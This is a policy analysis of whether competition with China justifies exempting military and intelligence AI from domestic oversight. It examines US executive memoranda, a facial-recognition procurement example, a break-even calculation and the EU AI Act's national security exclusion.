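# Foreign-competition arguments for exempting national security AI from domestic oversight

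## What oversight of national security AI consists of, and what an exemption removes

National security AI is AI that a government builds, buys or uses for military, defence or intelligence purposes. Examples include software that picks out vehicles in satellite images, translates intercepted calls or helps a drone find its way. Many governments have rules on how public bodies may use AI, including tests before use, published registers and ways to appeal, but they often exempt national security AI. One of several reasons officials give is foreign competition. They argue that a rival state, today usually China, is ahead or catching up and does not follow such rules, so a country that slows its own agencies with checks will fall behind. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in the US military and intelligence agencies, President Trump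 wrote that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used such AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

The more oversight a country would give up by accepting the foreign-competition argument, the stronger that argument has to be. It is hard to tell how much oversight would be lost from the word "exemption" alone, because an agency can be exempt from publishing a list of its AI systems and still face auditors and judges.

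### Five forms of oversight

Oversight here means checks on an agency by someone other than the people running the programme. Approval requires an official, a commissioner or a judge to agree before the agency may switch a system on or use it on somebody. Testing and evaluation measure how often the system is right and how it fails, preferably in conditions close to those in the field. In a later audit, inspectors with a right to see files and question staff compare what the agency does with what the rules allow. Reporting means telling the legislature or the public which systems the agency has and what it does with them. In court review, a judge rules on whether a particular use was lawful, usually because somebody has sued or prosecutors want to rely on the result.

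These five parts of oversight depend on each other. Auditors have little to review without test records, and people will not sue over a system they have never heard of.

In the United States, agency heads and their chief AI officers approve uses of AI, and the agencies' own test offices test the systems. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the audit arm of Congress) conduct audits, congressional committees receive reports, and federal courts hear cases. In the United Kingdom, ministers and independent judicial commissioners approve the intelligence agencies' most intrusive warrants, and the Ministry of Defence tests its own systems. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the National Audit Office carry out inspections, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee receives reports, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints. In the European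 Union, oversight falls mostly to each member state's ministries, auditors, parliaments and courts, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the EU's AI Act also excludes it.

### The "national security system"

Many US exemptions depend on one legal category, the national security system. The statutory definition, as reproduced by the federal standards body NIST, covers any information system that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for codes and code-breaking related to national security, for command of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. It also covers any system that is critical to directly carrying out a military or intelligence mission, but routine office systems such as payroll, finance and logistics do not count as critical. The definition also includes systems that are permanently protected because they hold classified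 information.

Whether a system belongs in the category therefore depends on the system itself, whoever owns it. The category includes a classified network at the State Department but not an ordinary Army payroll program. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), an order on the cybersecurity of these systems, the president noted that the ones in civilian agencies "play an important role in many military and intelligence missions". He also ordered a working group to determine which civilian systems belong in the category, so the line is evidently not always clear even to the agencies that have to apply it.

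### How an exemption works

An exemption is any rule that removes or lightens oversight for national security AI, whatever its legal form. For US federal agencies, the main general rule on AI is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. It is strictest on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, write an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment, and have an official sign to accept the risk. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system and train its operators, and people adversely affected by a decision should have access to a human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

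The broadest exemption is a scope exclusion, under which a rule does not apply to national security uses at all. M-25-21 has one for AI that is a component of a national security system. The draft of its 2024 predecessor had a similar clause, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called for an end to the "wholesale exemptions" of national security systems and the intelligence agencies in its *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget*. OMB (2024) kept the exclusion for national security systems, citing the limits of its legal authority, because the executive order behind the memorandum had reserved such systems for a separate presidential document. That reason does not involve foreign rivals, so the existence of an exemption does not by itself show that concern about competition led to it.

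A waiver lifts a rule in a single case. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, as far as law and policy permit, publish a summary. These steps create a written record of each waiver, whereas a scope exclusion requires no record.

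Sometimes a government puts national security AI under separate, usually lighter rules. The United States did this with the framework that accompanied NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI, until the White House rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. The framework was lighter in only some respects. According to the law firm Covington, it required agencies to test and assess high-impact systems much as civilian agencies did, and it banned some uses outright, which the civilian rules did not. But the yearly inventories went to the president's national security adviser, while civilian agencies post theirs online.

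Internal rules can also replace outside ones. OMB encourages but does not require the intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must instead follow *ICD 505*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, each agency's chief AI officer oversees that agency's AI and reports progress to the chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community "upon request". Congress requires the Director by statute to have such rules, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026), but leaves much of their content, including their provisions on audits, to the Director.

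Under a secrecy exemption, an agency still carries out the check but does not publish it. US agencies must write privacy impact assessments for electronic systems that hold personal information, and OMB (2003) told them to publish these as a general rule. The Department of Justice (2011) explained that an agency may withhold an assessment if the agency itself decides that publication would raise security concerns or reveal classified or sensitive information.

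### One tool, two buyers

Suppose a company sells a facial-matching tool. An officer photographs a face, and the software compares it with a large store of images and shows the likely matches. An immigration agency buys the tool first. Later, a foreign intelligence service buys the same tool to identify people in photographs from abroad.

The case is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* (2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has bought licences for the facial recognition service Clearview AI for its National Targeting Center and for Border Patrol intelligence units. Army special forces have also bought licences, according to the same trade publication's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*. The civilian half of the example closely resembles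 Mobile Fortify, an app that agents of CBP and of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used since May 2025 to check faces and fingerprints against government records.

**Approval.** OMB presumes that biometric identification in law enforcement is high-impact, so the immigration agency must complete the assessment, internal review and sign-off before anyone uses the tool. It must also complete a privacy impact assessment. Agencies may apply these requirements more loosely in practice. EPIC (2025) and other campaign groups complained in a letter about Mobile Fortify that ICE had never assessed the app specifically, because privacy officers at ICE and CBP had decided that existing paperwork was enough.

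OMB does not require the intelligence service to take any of these steps. The service is exempt because it is an intelligence agency and, separately, because the tool is part of a national security system. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires privacy impact assessments, but not for national security systems. The service's own management and its chief AI officer now decide whether to approve the tool. NSPM-11 called for a new policy on AI in national security systems by early September 2026, but apparently no public version has appeared.

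**Testing.** The immigration agency has to test the tool under conditions that reflect real-world use. If the vendor won't give it access to the model, the agency must at least run data through the model and check the results. This duty has also been hard to enforce. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), said in a statement reported by MeriTalk that ICE does not own the models behind Mobile Fortify and neither trained nor tested them itself.

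The intelligence service still has a duty to test, because the White House ordered testing, evaluation, validation and verification across the military and intelligence agencies. The stated aims are to make systems secure, reliable, available and able to work together. The civilian impact assessment must also cover how the tool may affect the privacy and civil rights of the people on camera. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads answerable for civil liberties but does not require such an assessment.

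**Audit.** Both buyers have inspectors general. The immigration agency can also expect audits by GAO, which has already examined this technology. GAO (2023) found that ICE began using facial recognition services in June 2019 but did not require training until 2021, and that the FBI, a user since 2018, still had no training requirement in April 2023. GAO has had more difficulty gaining access to intelligence agencies, so it would probably audit the second buyer less. Intelligence agencies still get some outside review. The FBI is both an intelligence agency and a police force, and in November 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported on its use of open-source intelligence tools. Biometric Update's *How commercial surveillance tools became essential to FBI investigations* names Clearview AI among those tools.

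The gap is widest in reporting. The immigration agency has to list the tool in a public inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI that is part of a national security system or used within the intelligence community, so the second purchase never appears in the inventory.

The DHS inventory gives some idea of what the public loses under an exemption. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the January 2026 edition disclosed that agents were already using Mobile Fortify although ICE had not finished its impact assessment and had no fail-safe or appeal process. It also listed 46 active uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that DHS officials had decided were not, and 51 that they accepted as high-impact. OMB had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet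 the minimum practices by April 3. The update DHS posted in July filled in most of the missing safeguard entries, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had downgraded or emptied others, some without explanation. It also found that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

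The civilian rules were not strict enough to stop an unfinished system from being used on the street, and the intelligence service does have some oversight. But outsiders found these failings because DHS had to publish. If the intelligence service skipped the same steps, those able to notice would be its own staff, its inspector general and the intelligence committees of Congress, which receive their reports mostly in secret.

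An exemption from M-25-21 barely changes court review on paper, because the memorandum gives members of the public no rights they could enforce. A person whom the immigration agency detains after a false match already has to rely on the Constitution and ordinary statutes, which an exemption leaves in place. But an exemption removes the agency's duty to offer a human review and an appeal, which is the remedy most people could realistically use. The larger practical obstacle is that someone whose face an intelligence service has matched in secret will rarely find out. The Constitution also offers little protection to foreigners abroad. People in certain approved countries can use a special complaints route through ODNI, but it covers only signals intelligence (mainly intercepted communications) and data that reached the United States from those countries.

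CBP has intelligence units but does not belong to the intelligence community, so the civilian rules should cover its Clearview licences unless the licences are part of a national security system. Biometric Update could not establish whether CBP had made the privacy determinations that a search tool of this size requires.

### What stays in place

An exemption from an AI rule leaves other laws in place. The Constitution binds both the intelligence service and the immigration agency, and in NSPM-11 the White House repeated that national security uses of AI must respect it and the laws that protect Americans' privacy. Surveillance statutes such as Section 702, which governs the collection of foreigners' communications from US companies, have their own court and procedures. If the armed forces use a facial match to choose a target, the laws of war still apply in full, so commanders must distinguish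 fighters from civilians and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain.

Congress also keeps control of funding. It approves the intelligence budget, most of it in classified form, and can refuse to fund a tool or attach conditions to the money.

NSPM-12 requires national security systems to meet or exceed the cybersecurity standards that NIST sets for other federal systems, unless the interagency committee in charge of their security decides otherwise. The director of the National Security Agency can examine these systems for weaknesses and issue emergency orders to the agencies that run them. Security inspectors would examine the facial-matching tool more closely at the intelligence service than at many civilian offices, but they would be checking whether a foreign power could break into it, not how often it picks the wrong face.

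## The competition argument, premise by premise

People who argue from foreign competition usually do so in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A rival state has a particular AI capability or will soon have it (the capability claim).
2. The rival does not bind itself by comparable rules (the constraint claim).
3. Domestic oversight costs enough time or secrecy to change the relative position of the two countries (the delay claim).
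4. No lighter form of oversight would avoid that cost.
5. The loss from falling behind exceeds the loss from weaker oversight.

Therefore, the government should exempt its national security AI from that oversight.

Few people state all five premises. In NSPM-11, the White House made the capability, constraint and delay claims in one paragraph, but then promised to maintain "rigorous oversight."

### The premises one at a time

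A claim about capability can be checked only if it is specific. "China is ahead in AI" could refer to chatbots, chips or the number of drones in service. Officials are sometimes more precise. Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes a warning about autonomous weapons specifically.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a typical constraint claim about President Biden's NSM-25 when he wrote in the institute's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* that "Competitors, including China, will not respect U.S. limitations or guardrails". Read literally, this is trivially true, because no country follows another's internal rules. The argument instead needs the claim that China has no comparable rules of its own or ignores them. Jack Shanahan, the general then in charge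 of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, came closer to this when he said that some potential adversaries were "likely not to" adhere to international norms (Defense One, 2019).

The claim about a rival's constraints, even if true, adds little to an estimate of when the rival will field a system. If analysts expect China to field one in 2028, that date should already reflect whatever rules China has. The claim is more useful for answering the objections that the rival's own procedures also slow it down and that the rival would hold back if the United States did.

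Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, accepted the capability and constraint claims but rejected the delay claim. *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024) describes rivals as being on a "persistent quest to leapfrog" US military and intelligence capabilities and unlikely to follow American principles. But Sullivan argued that making AI secure and trustworthy "will actually enable us to move faster", because people are slow to adopt a system they do not trust. He compared this to early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. Someone can therefore fear the same rivals and reach the opposite conclusion about oversight, though Sullivan gave no measurements showing that oversight speeds up military AI.

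The delay claim also includes a concern about secrecy. A rival might learn from a public list of AI systems which ones to copy or how to defeat them. A closed briefing to a congressional committee carries much less of that risk, so the harm from oversight depends on which form a government chooses.

That is why the argument needs the premise that nothing lighter would work. Pugh asked the government to "not go too far" and to keep reviewing which uses it banned or restricted, which supports lighter oversight rather than an exemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, proposed that testing, evaluation and oversight at the Pentagon be "modernized, not eliminated", with investment in test environments and red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It warned that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption and endanger soldiers.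 The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticizes the Pentagon for adopting AI too slowly while China speeds up, but also defends the Pentagon's human oversight and accountability rules.

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, stated the last premise most clearly in a January 2026 memo. It told military leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend. The memo did not estimate the size of either risk. The Navy adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

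### The argument at its strongest

The argument is most persuasive when the delay recurs. For example, a military might use software to direct its air defences against drone swarms. If a rival changes its swarms every three months and the military's testers take five months to approve each software update, the rival will have replaced the swarm that an update was designed for before the update is approved. A head start would not help, because every update would still be delayed by five months. In its memo, the Department of War raises a similar worry about commercial AI models, which it wants the military to have within 30 days of their public release.

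Falling behind China in military AI could also be very dangerous. In *Michele Flournoy Statement*, Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, warned that if China overtook the United States, its forces might operate at a tempo "beyond what the United States can match" and pose a greater danger to American networks and infrastructure. She thought the United States could lose the military superiority that protects its allies. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* adds that the race has no clear endpoint, so even a brief gap in capability could have long-term consequences. A defender of exemptions can also argue that a country that loses a major war may lose its courts and auditors.

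But high stakes alone do not lead to an exemption. Flournoy wanted the Pentagon to adopt "responsible AI" faster. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes a "realist" camp in Washington that believes the United States "must become China to beat China", but the example is a larger defence research budget, which does not require dropping audits.

If all five premises hold for the air-defence software, they support exempting it from the slow approval step until approval gets faster or the threat changes. They do not support ending later audits, which need not delay updates, or exempting a tool that translates documents. A waiver with an expiry date would fit this case. The premises would have to hold for every national security AI system to support a scope exclusion covering them all.

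The argument also depends on how long the advantage lasts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the general belief that countries must give up AI safety rules to win the race, and divides it into three assumptions. Two of them roughly match the delay claim and the comparison of losses. The third is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri argues that rivals catch up within months, so a country accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit. But he allows that a year of superiority might be worth the sacrifice if it brought decisive strategic benefits. That exception matters a great deal for a military, because a war could happen within that year.

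### Arguments that resemble it

Officials give other reasons for exempting national security AI, and several involve the same foreign states. One way to distinguish these reasons from the competition argument is to ask whether they would still make sense if the rival's technology were ten years behind.

Unlike the competition argument, the threat argument would still apply if no rival were developing AI. It holds that oversight must yield because an agency has to stop an attack or espionage, and a terrorist group with no AI programme can still plant a bomb. The two arguments can appear together. In the same speech, Sullivan warned separately of theft and espionage against American AI companies and proposed more intelligence work to counter both, which would be sensible whoever the thief was.

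The sovereignty argument is about who has the power to make the rule. The limits on the EU's and OMB's powers are both examples, and neither depends on what China can do.

The secrecy argument is that disclosure would reveal sources, methods or weaknesses to someone who could exploit them, even a smuggler. That justifies withholding a document, but not skipping the check it records. The argument overlaps with the delay claim only when the worry is that disclosure would help a rival catch up technologically.

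The economic case for lighter regulation of civilian AI is the easiest to confuse with the competition argument, because the two often use the same words. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by innovating and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could weaken both competitiveness and national security. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, made a similar argument, quoted in Lawfare: "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". According to the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*, industry interests have used the race to oppose antitrust action, and the same reasoning can be used against privacy rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the race story to technology executives and investors who benefit from it, including Marc Andreessen, who used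 it in an essay against AI safety regulation.

In these cases, the rules bind companies that sell to the public. An exemption for national security AI frees a government agency that can detain or kill people and can hide its mistakes by classifying them. Evidence that a privacy law slows down a start-up is therefore weak evidence that an auditor slows down an air force. The one real connection is that the military wants commercial models soon after release, so a civilian rule that delays the release could also delay the military. Some commentators ignore the difference between regulating companies and overseeing agencies. R Street Institute's *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* makes foreign rivalry the "guiding light" for both civilian and national security AI.

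People also make the constraint claim outside debates about oversight. In April 2026, Palantir, which sells software to the military and intelligence agencies, wrote in a manifesto that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, reads this as aimed at technology workers who refuse military projects. Employee protest is not oversight in the sense used here, so the manifesto is not an argument for an exemption.

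### Deciding whether an exemption rests on it

The relevant evidence is the text of the exemption and its official record: preambles, explanatory notes, committee reports, and statements by the people who wrote or approved it. Remarks by lobbyists and think tanks count only if the people who wrote or approved the exemption adopted them. An official must also connect the foreign rival to less approval, testing, audit, reporting or court review. Saying that China makes AI urgent is not enough, since that could equally be a reason for more funding.

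- The argument is explicit if the record gives a rival's progress or lack of rules as the main reason for reducing oversight.
- It is one reason among several if the record also gives other reasons that could support the exemption on their own.
- It is absent if the record gives only other reasons, or none.

To apply the rule quickly, a reader can strike out every sentence about the rival. If the remaining sentences do little to justify the exemption, the competition argument is explicit.

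OMB cited only its legal authority when it excluded national security systems in 2024, so the competition argument is absent there. The Department of War memo makes the argument explicitly, citing an arms race as the reason to move quickly. It sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it lists testing and certification among the processes to speed up. NSPM-11 is a mixed case because, besides competition, the White House complained about dependence on single vendors and stressed the chain of command.

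NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so its public text may not contain all the reasons. The rule applies only to what governments have published, so "absent" means that nobody gave the reason in public, though someone may still have given it in private.

### Ahead or behind, the same conclusion

Since 2021, people have disagreed about whether the United States or China leads in AI but have given much the same advice. The Atlantic Council's *Eye to eye in AI* cites an October 2021 Financial Times report in which the Pentagon's former software chief said the United States had already lost the AI fight to China. The think tank rejected that view but still warned that time was short. In 2024, Sullivan said America led but that its lead was "not guaranteed". In January 2026, the Department of War told the military to "build on its lead".

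The plainest example came in May 2026, when President Trump cancelled the signing of an order hours before it was due to take place. The order would have created a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful commercial AI models before their release. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reported the remark in June, the day after Trump signed a version that cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. The order concerned commercial models, so this was not a military exemption, but the reasoning is the same.

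In July, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot topped an American coding leaderboard. The newsletter Debate Arguments reports that some people declared that China had erased the US lead, and that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called regulation "how you lose the AI race". Within about two months, people had argued against rules both on the grounds that the US was ahead and on the grounds that it no longer was.

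The competition argument can hold for both the leading country and the trailing one if the gap between them is small compared with the delay from oversight. Three months of testing would cut a two-year lead to 21 months, and skipping the tests would cut a two-year deficit to 21 months. In either case the delay is unlikely to change who has the better system when it matters, but near parity it easily could. An advocate should therefore say how many months separate the two sides and how many months the oversight takes.

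The advocate could coherently reply that every month matters equally, whatever the size of the gap. But then the capability claim no longer supports the conclusion, and news of a Chinese breakthrough should not affect the case for exemption.

Evidence can count against the argument if its supporters say in advance what would count. Measurements might show that the gap between the two countries is much longer than the delay oversight causes, or the rival's own approvals might take as long. An agency's records might show that contracting took up the months blamed on testing. A trial of lighter oversight might deliver systems on time. But no measurement of the rival's progress can count against the argument if supporters would treat any result, whether ahead, level or behind, as confirming the need for an exemption.

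Secrecy makes such commitments hard to enforce. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, points out that the Pentagon memo assumes the race without arguing for it, and says that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. The second claim is too strong for public models, which outsiders test all the time, but more convincing for classified military systems, whose performance outsiders cannot check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if it hears that a race is on. The competition argument could therefore produce some of its own evidence.

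### A break-even example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a decisive loss to a rival, such as defeat in a major war, would cost a country 1,000 units of harm. Dropping oversight of its national security AI would cost 10 units over the next decade, through wrongful detentions, strikes on the wrong targets and systems that do not work. Exemption pays if

*increase in the chance of decisive loss caused by oversight × 1,000 > 10*

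so oversight would have to raise that chance by more than one percentage point.

The relative size of that increase depends on the starting risk. If the country faces a 20% chance of decisive loss without oversight, oversight has to raise it to 21%, an increase of a twentieth. If the chance is 5%, oversight has to raise it to 6%, an increase of a fifth. If it is 0.5%, oversight has to triple it to 1.5%. A high risk of defeat alone is not enough, because if the chance is 20% with or without oversight, the country gains nothing from an exemption.

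One percentage point is harder to reach than it may sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance of war with the rival during the decade, a 20% chance that AI would decide such a war, and a 5% chance that the delay from oversight would make the country lose its advantage at the critical moment. The product is a tenth of a percentage point, or 1 unit of expected loss against 10 units of harm from weaker oversight. With the other numbers unchanged, the 5% would have to be 50% for the expected loss to equal the harm.

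A tenfold change in any input changes the result tenfold. Raising the stakes to 10,000 units would also make the exemption break even. But someone who counts catastrophes that large has to count them on both sides, because AI that nobody outside the programme has checked might start a war by mistake. If such a war would be as bad as defeat, the size of the stakes cancels out. Leaving smaller harms aside, the question is then whether oversight raises the chance of defeat more than it lowers the chance of an accidental war.

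The answer then depends mainly on the effect of the delay, which is also the input with the widest plausible range. The effect could be large if both militaries are close to a single threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives nuclear weapons as an example of such an all-or-nothing technology, but argues that most technologies are different. The blog allows for an exception if AI rapidly improves itself, since a six-month lead could then become enormous, though it expresses doubt that this would happen under current methods. The effect could be close to zero if one side has a comfortable margin. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one, although that measures what a country could build, not what its military has in use. If Sullivan is right that trusted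 systems enter service sooner, the effect is negative, and an exemption would not be worthwhile however high the stakes.

Lighter oversight can change the result even when the delay is serious. Suppose full oversight raises the chance of decisive loss by two percentage points, while a lighter form raises it by 0.4 points and prevents 8 of the 10 units of harm. In the lighter form, auditors with security clearances test systems while personnel are already trying them out.

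| Option (invented numbers) | Expected loss from delay | Harm from weaker oversight | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full oversight | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Lighter oversight | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Exemption | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, an exemption is 10 units better than full oversight but 4 units worse than the lighter form of oversight. An official with accurate numbers would still choose wrongly if they compared the exemption only with the slowest available procedure.

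## Exclusions for defence and security in AI laws

Legislators who exempt national security AI from a general AI law usually leave some record of their reasons. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a detailed example. It bans some uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that police use. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security uses from the act's scope.

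### What the EU exclusion covers

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act first says that the act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It then exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Finally, it exempts systems that have not been sold or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. The act would therefore not apply to a system on another continent that analyses satellite images for a European defence ministry.

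The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. An earlier draft of the exclusion covered systems "developed or used exclusively" for an excluded purpose, according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The final text drops "developed", so the exclusion depends on what a system is sold and used for, not on what its engineers originally intended.

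*Recital 24*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the act's articles, and it explains the consequences of the exclusion. If somebody uses a military system for another purpose, such as humanitarian work or policing, the act applies to that use, even if it is temporary. The act also applies to a product sold for both excluded and ordinary purposes, but it doesn't cover an army's or intelligence service's use of that product for its own purposes.

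In the EU AI Act, the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" extends the exclusion to private companies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), whether the exclusion applies depends on the purpose of the work, whoever does it. The act does not cover a contractor that identifies faces in live video for an intelligence agency, but by the same logic it probably covers an army that uses its image-recognition software to find earthquake survivors.

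The Commission uses the EU Court of Justice's definition of "national security", which is protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". That includes preventing terrorism but not road safety or the running of the courts. The Commission adds that the act covers the EU's own security agencies, such as the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex.

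### One product for an army and a police force

Suppose a company sells live facial recognition software to an army looking for foreign agents near its bases and to a city police force looking for suspects in the street. The European Commission uses nearly the same example and concludes that the company must make the product comply with the EU AI Act, because it sells the software for both purposes.

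The EU's AI Act restricts the use of live facial recognition in public places by the police but not by the army. The police may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding the victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or locating people suspected of listed offences. Even then, they need a national law that permits the use, an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, and prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. They must also notify the authorities of each use.

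The result changes if the company sells to only one of them, or if one lends the software to the other.

| Situation | Does the act apply to the sale? | Does it apply to the use? |
|---|---|---|
| Company sells only to the army, which uses the software for defence | No | No |
| Company sells to both; the army uses it for defence | Yes | No |
| Company sells to both; the police use it to find suspects | Yes | Yes |
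| Company sells only to the army, which lends it to the police | No | Yes, and the police must check compliance first |
| Company sells only to the police, who lend it to the army for defence | Yes | No |

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that suppliers to both the civilian and national security markets will have to develop at least two versions, one that complies with the act and one that does not. That seems too strong, since an army can buy the version that complies. A second version makes sense only if the army wants something the act forbids or makes expensive, such as a tool that builds a face database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. The act bans the sale of such tools for police use, but the exclusion lifts the act's bans along with its other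 rules. Vogiatzoglou herself doubts that building systems solely for national security customers would be profitable.

The hardest cases involve the police. Investigating a bomb plot is police work, but the Court's definition of national security also covers terrorism. Under the Court's test, a threat to national security is graver and more specific than the general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime. As Verfassungsblog points out, a company cannot apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because the threat does not exist yet. ECNL gives the example of Pegasus, spyware nominally made only for national security, which agencies allegedly also used for law enforcement and abused there too.

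For now, the army and the police are treated less differently than the text of the act implies, because most duties for high-risk systems have not started, although the bans have applied since February 2025. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for the category that includes police systems now start on 2 December 2027. The regulation also changed other paragraphs of Article 2, but not the security exclusion.

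### How governments widened the exclusion

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, excluded only AI for "military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which was then chairing negotiations among national governments in the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise text that also excluded AI for national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and several digital-rights groups objected that governments could then use even banned systems by invoking national security.

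*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation for the journalism organisation Investigate Europe, draws on more than 100 documents obtained from closed meetings of EU member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes of the 18 November 2022 meeting, the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted the exclusion to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the armed forces. At a later meeting, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France.

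The Council settled its negotiating position on the day France spoke. Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU institutions, reported that the text included exemptions for the military, defence and national security, as "a number of Member States" had wanted.

The European Parliament resisted the exclusion until the final negotiations in December 2023. For police use of the most sensitive systems, it won requirements for authorisation by an independent authority, registration and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but it could not extend them to national security. According to Maggiore and colleagues, a state that considers surveillance of a public space necessary for national security does not need a national agency's approval or an entry in a public register. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in the Parliament told them. Without approval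 and reporting requirements, an auditor or a claimant would lack much of the information they need.

The investigation may overstate how far the police can benefit. Maggiore and colleagues wrote that officers with "national security concerns" could freely use AI surveillance at climate demonstrations. Two weeks later, the European Commission took a narrower view in its guidelines, which treat preventing threats to public security as ordinary police work covered by the act. The guidelines do not bind the courts, however, and a government has some room to stretch the term "national security" until a judge stops it. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer whom the journalists interviewed, expected the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

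### The reasons the governments gave

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives three grounds for the exclusion, none of which concerns foreign rivals. The first is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The second is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military uses of AI. The third is that national security work has its own "operational needs" and national rules.

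The first ground is an argument about sovereignty, and its validity does not depend on how advanced foreign militaries are. It concerns only the limits of the EU's powers, so it gives France or Italy no reason to exempt their own agencies from the same tests. The second ground suits weapons better than some other military systems. ECNL asked whether it would cover an army that uses facial and emotion recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission, which may not involve lethal force.

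"Operational needs" is the vaguest of the three. It could mean secrecy, speed or the need to stop an attack, and someone worried about China could read the delay claim into it. But the recital does not state that claim, so it does not count under the rule set out earlier.

Governments made more specific arguments about the act's police provisions. In November 2023 France made a threat-based argument that police should be able to search for people by visible signs of religious or political belief if those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Spain's ambassador defended software that predicts crime as "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", and Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban on live biometric identification. These remarks show what governments wanted to do with AI at home, but they concern police rules, which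 are separate from the exclusion for defence and national security.

In the minutes that Maggiore and colleagues describe, a French warning of 15 November 2023 comes closest to a competition argument. The delegation said that if the act did not permit wider use of the technologies, companies might move to "regions where fundamental rights did not play a role". Like the constraint claim, this warning assumes that other places have weaker rules. But France was making the economic case for lighter regulation, based on where companies would do business, and did not say that a foreign army or intelligence service would gain an advantage.

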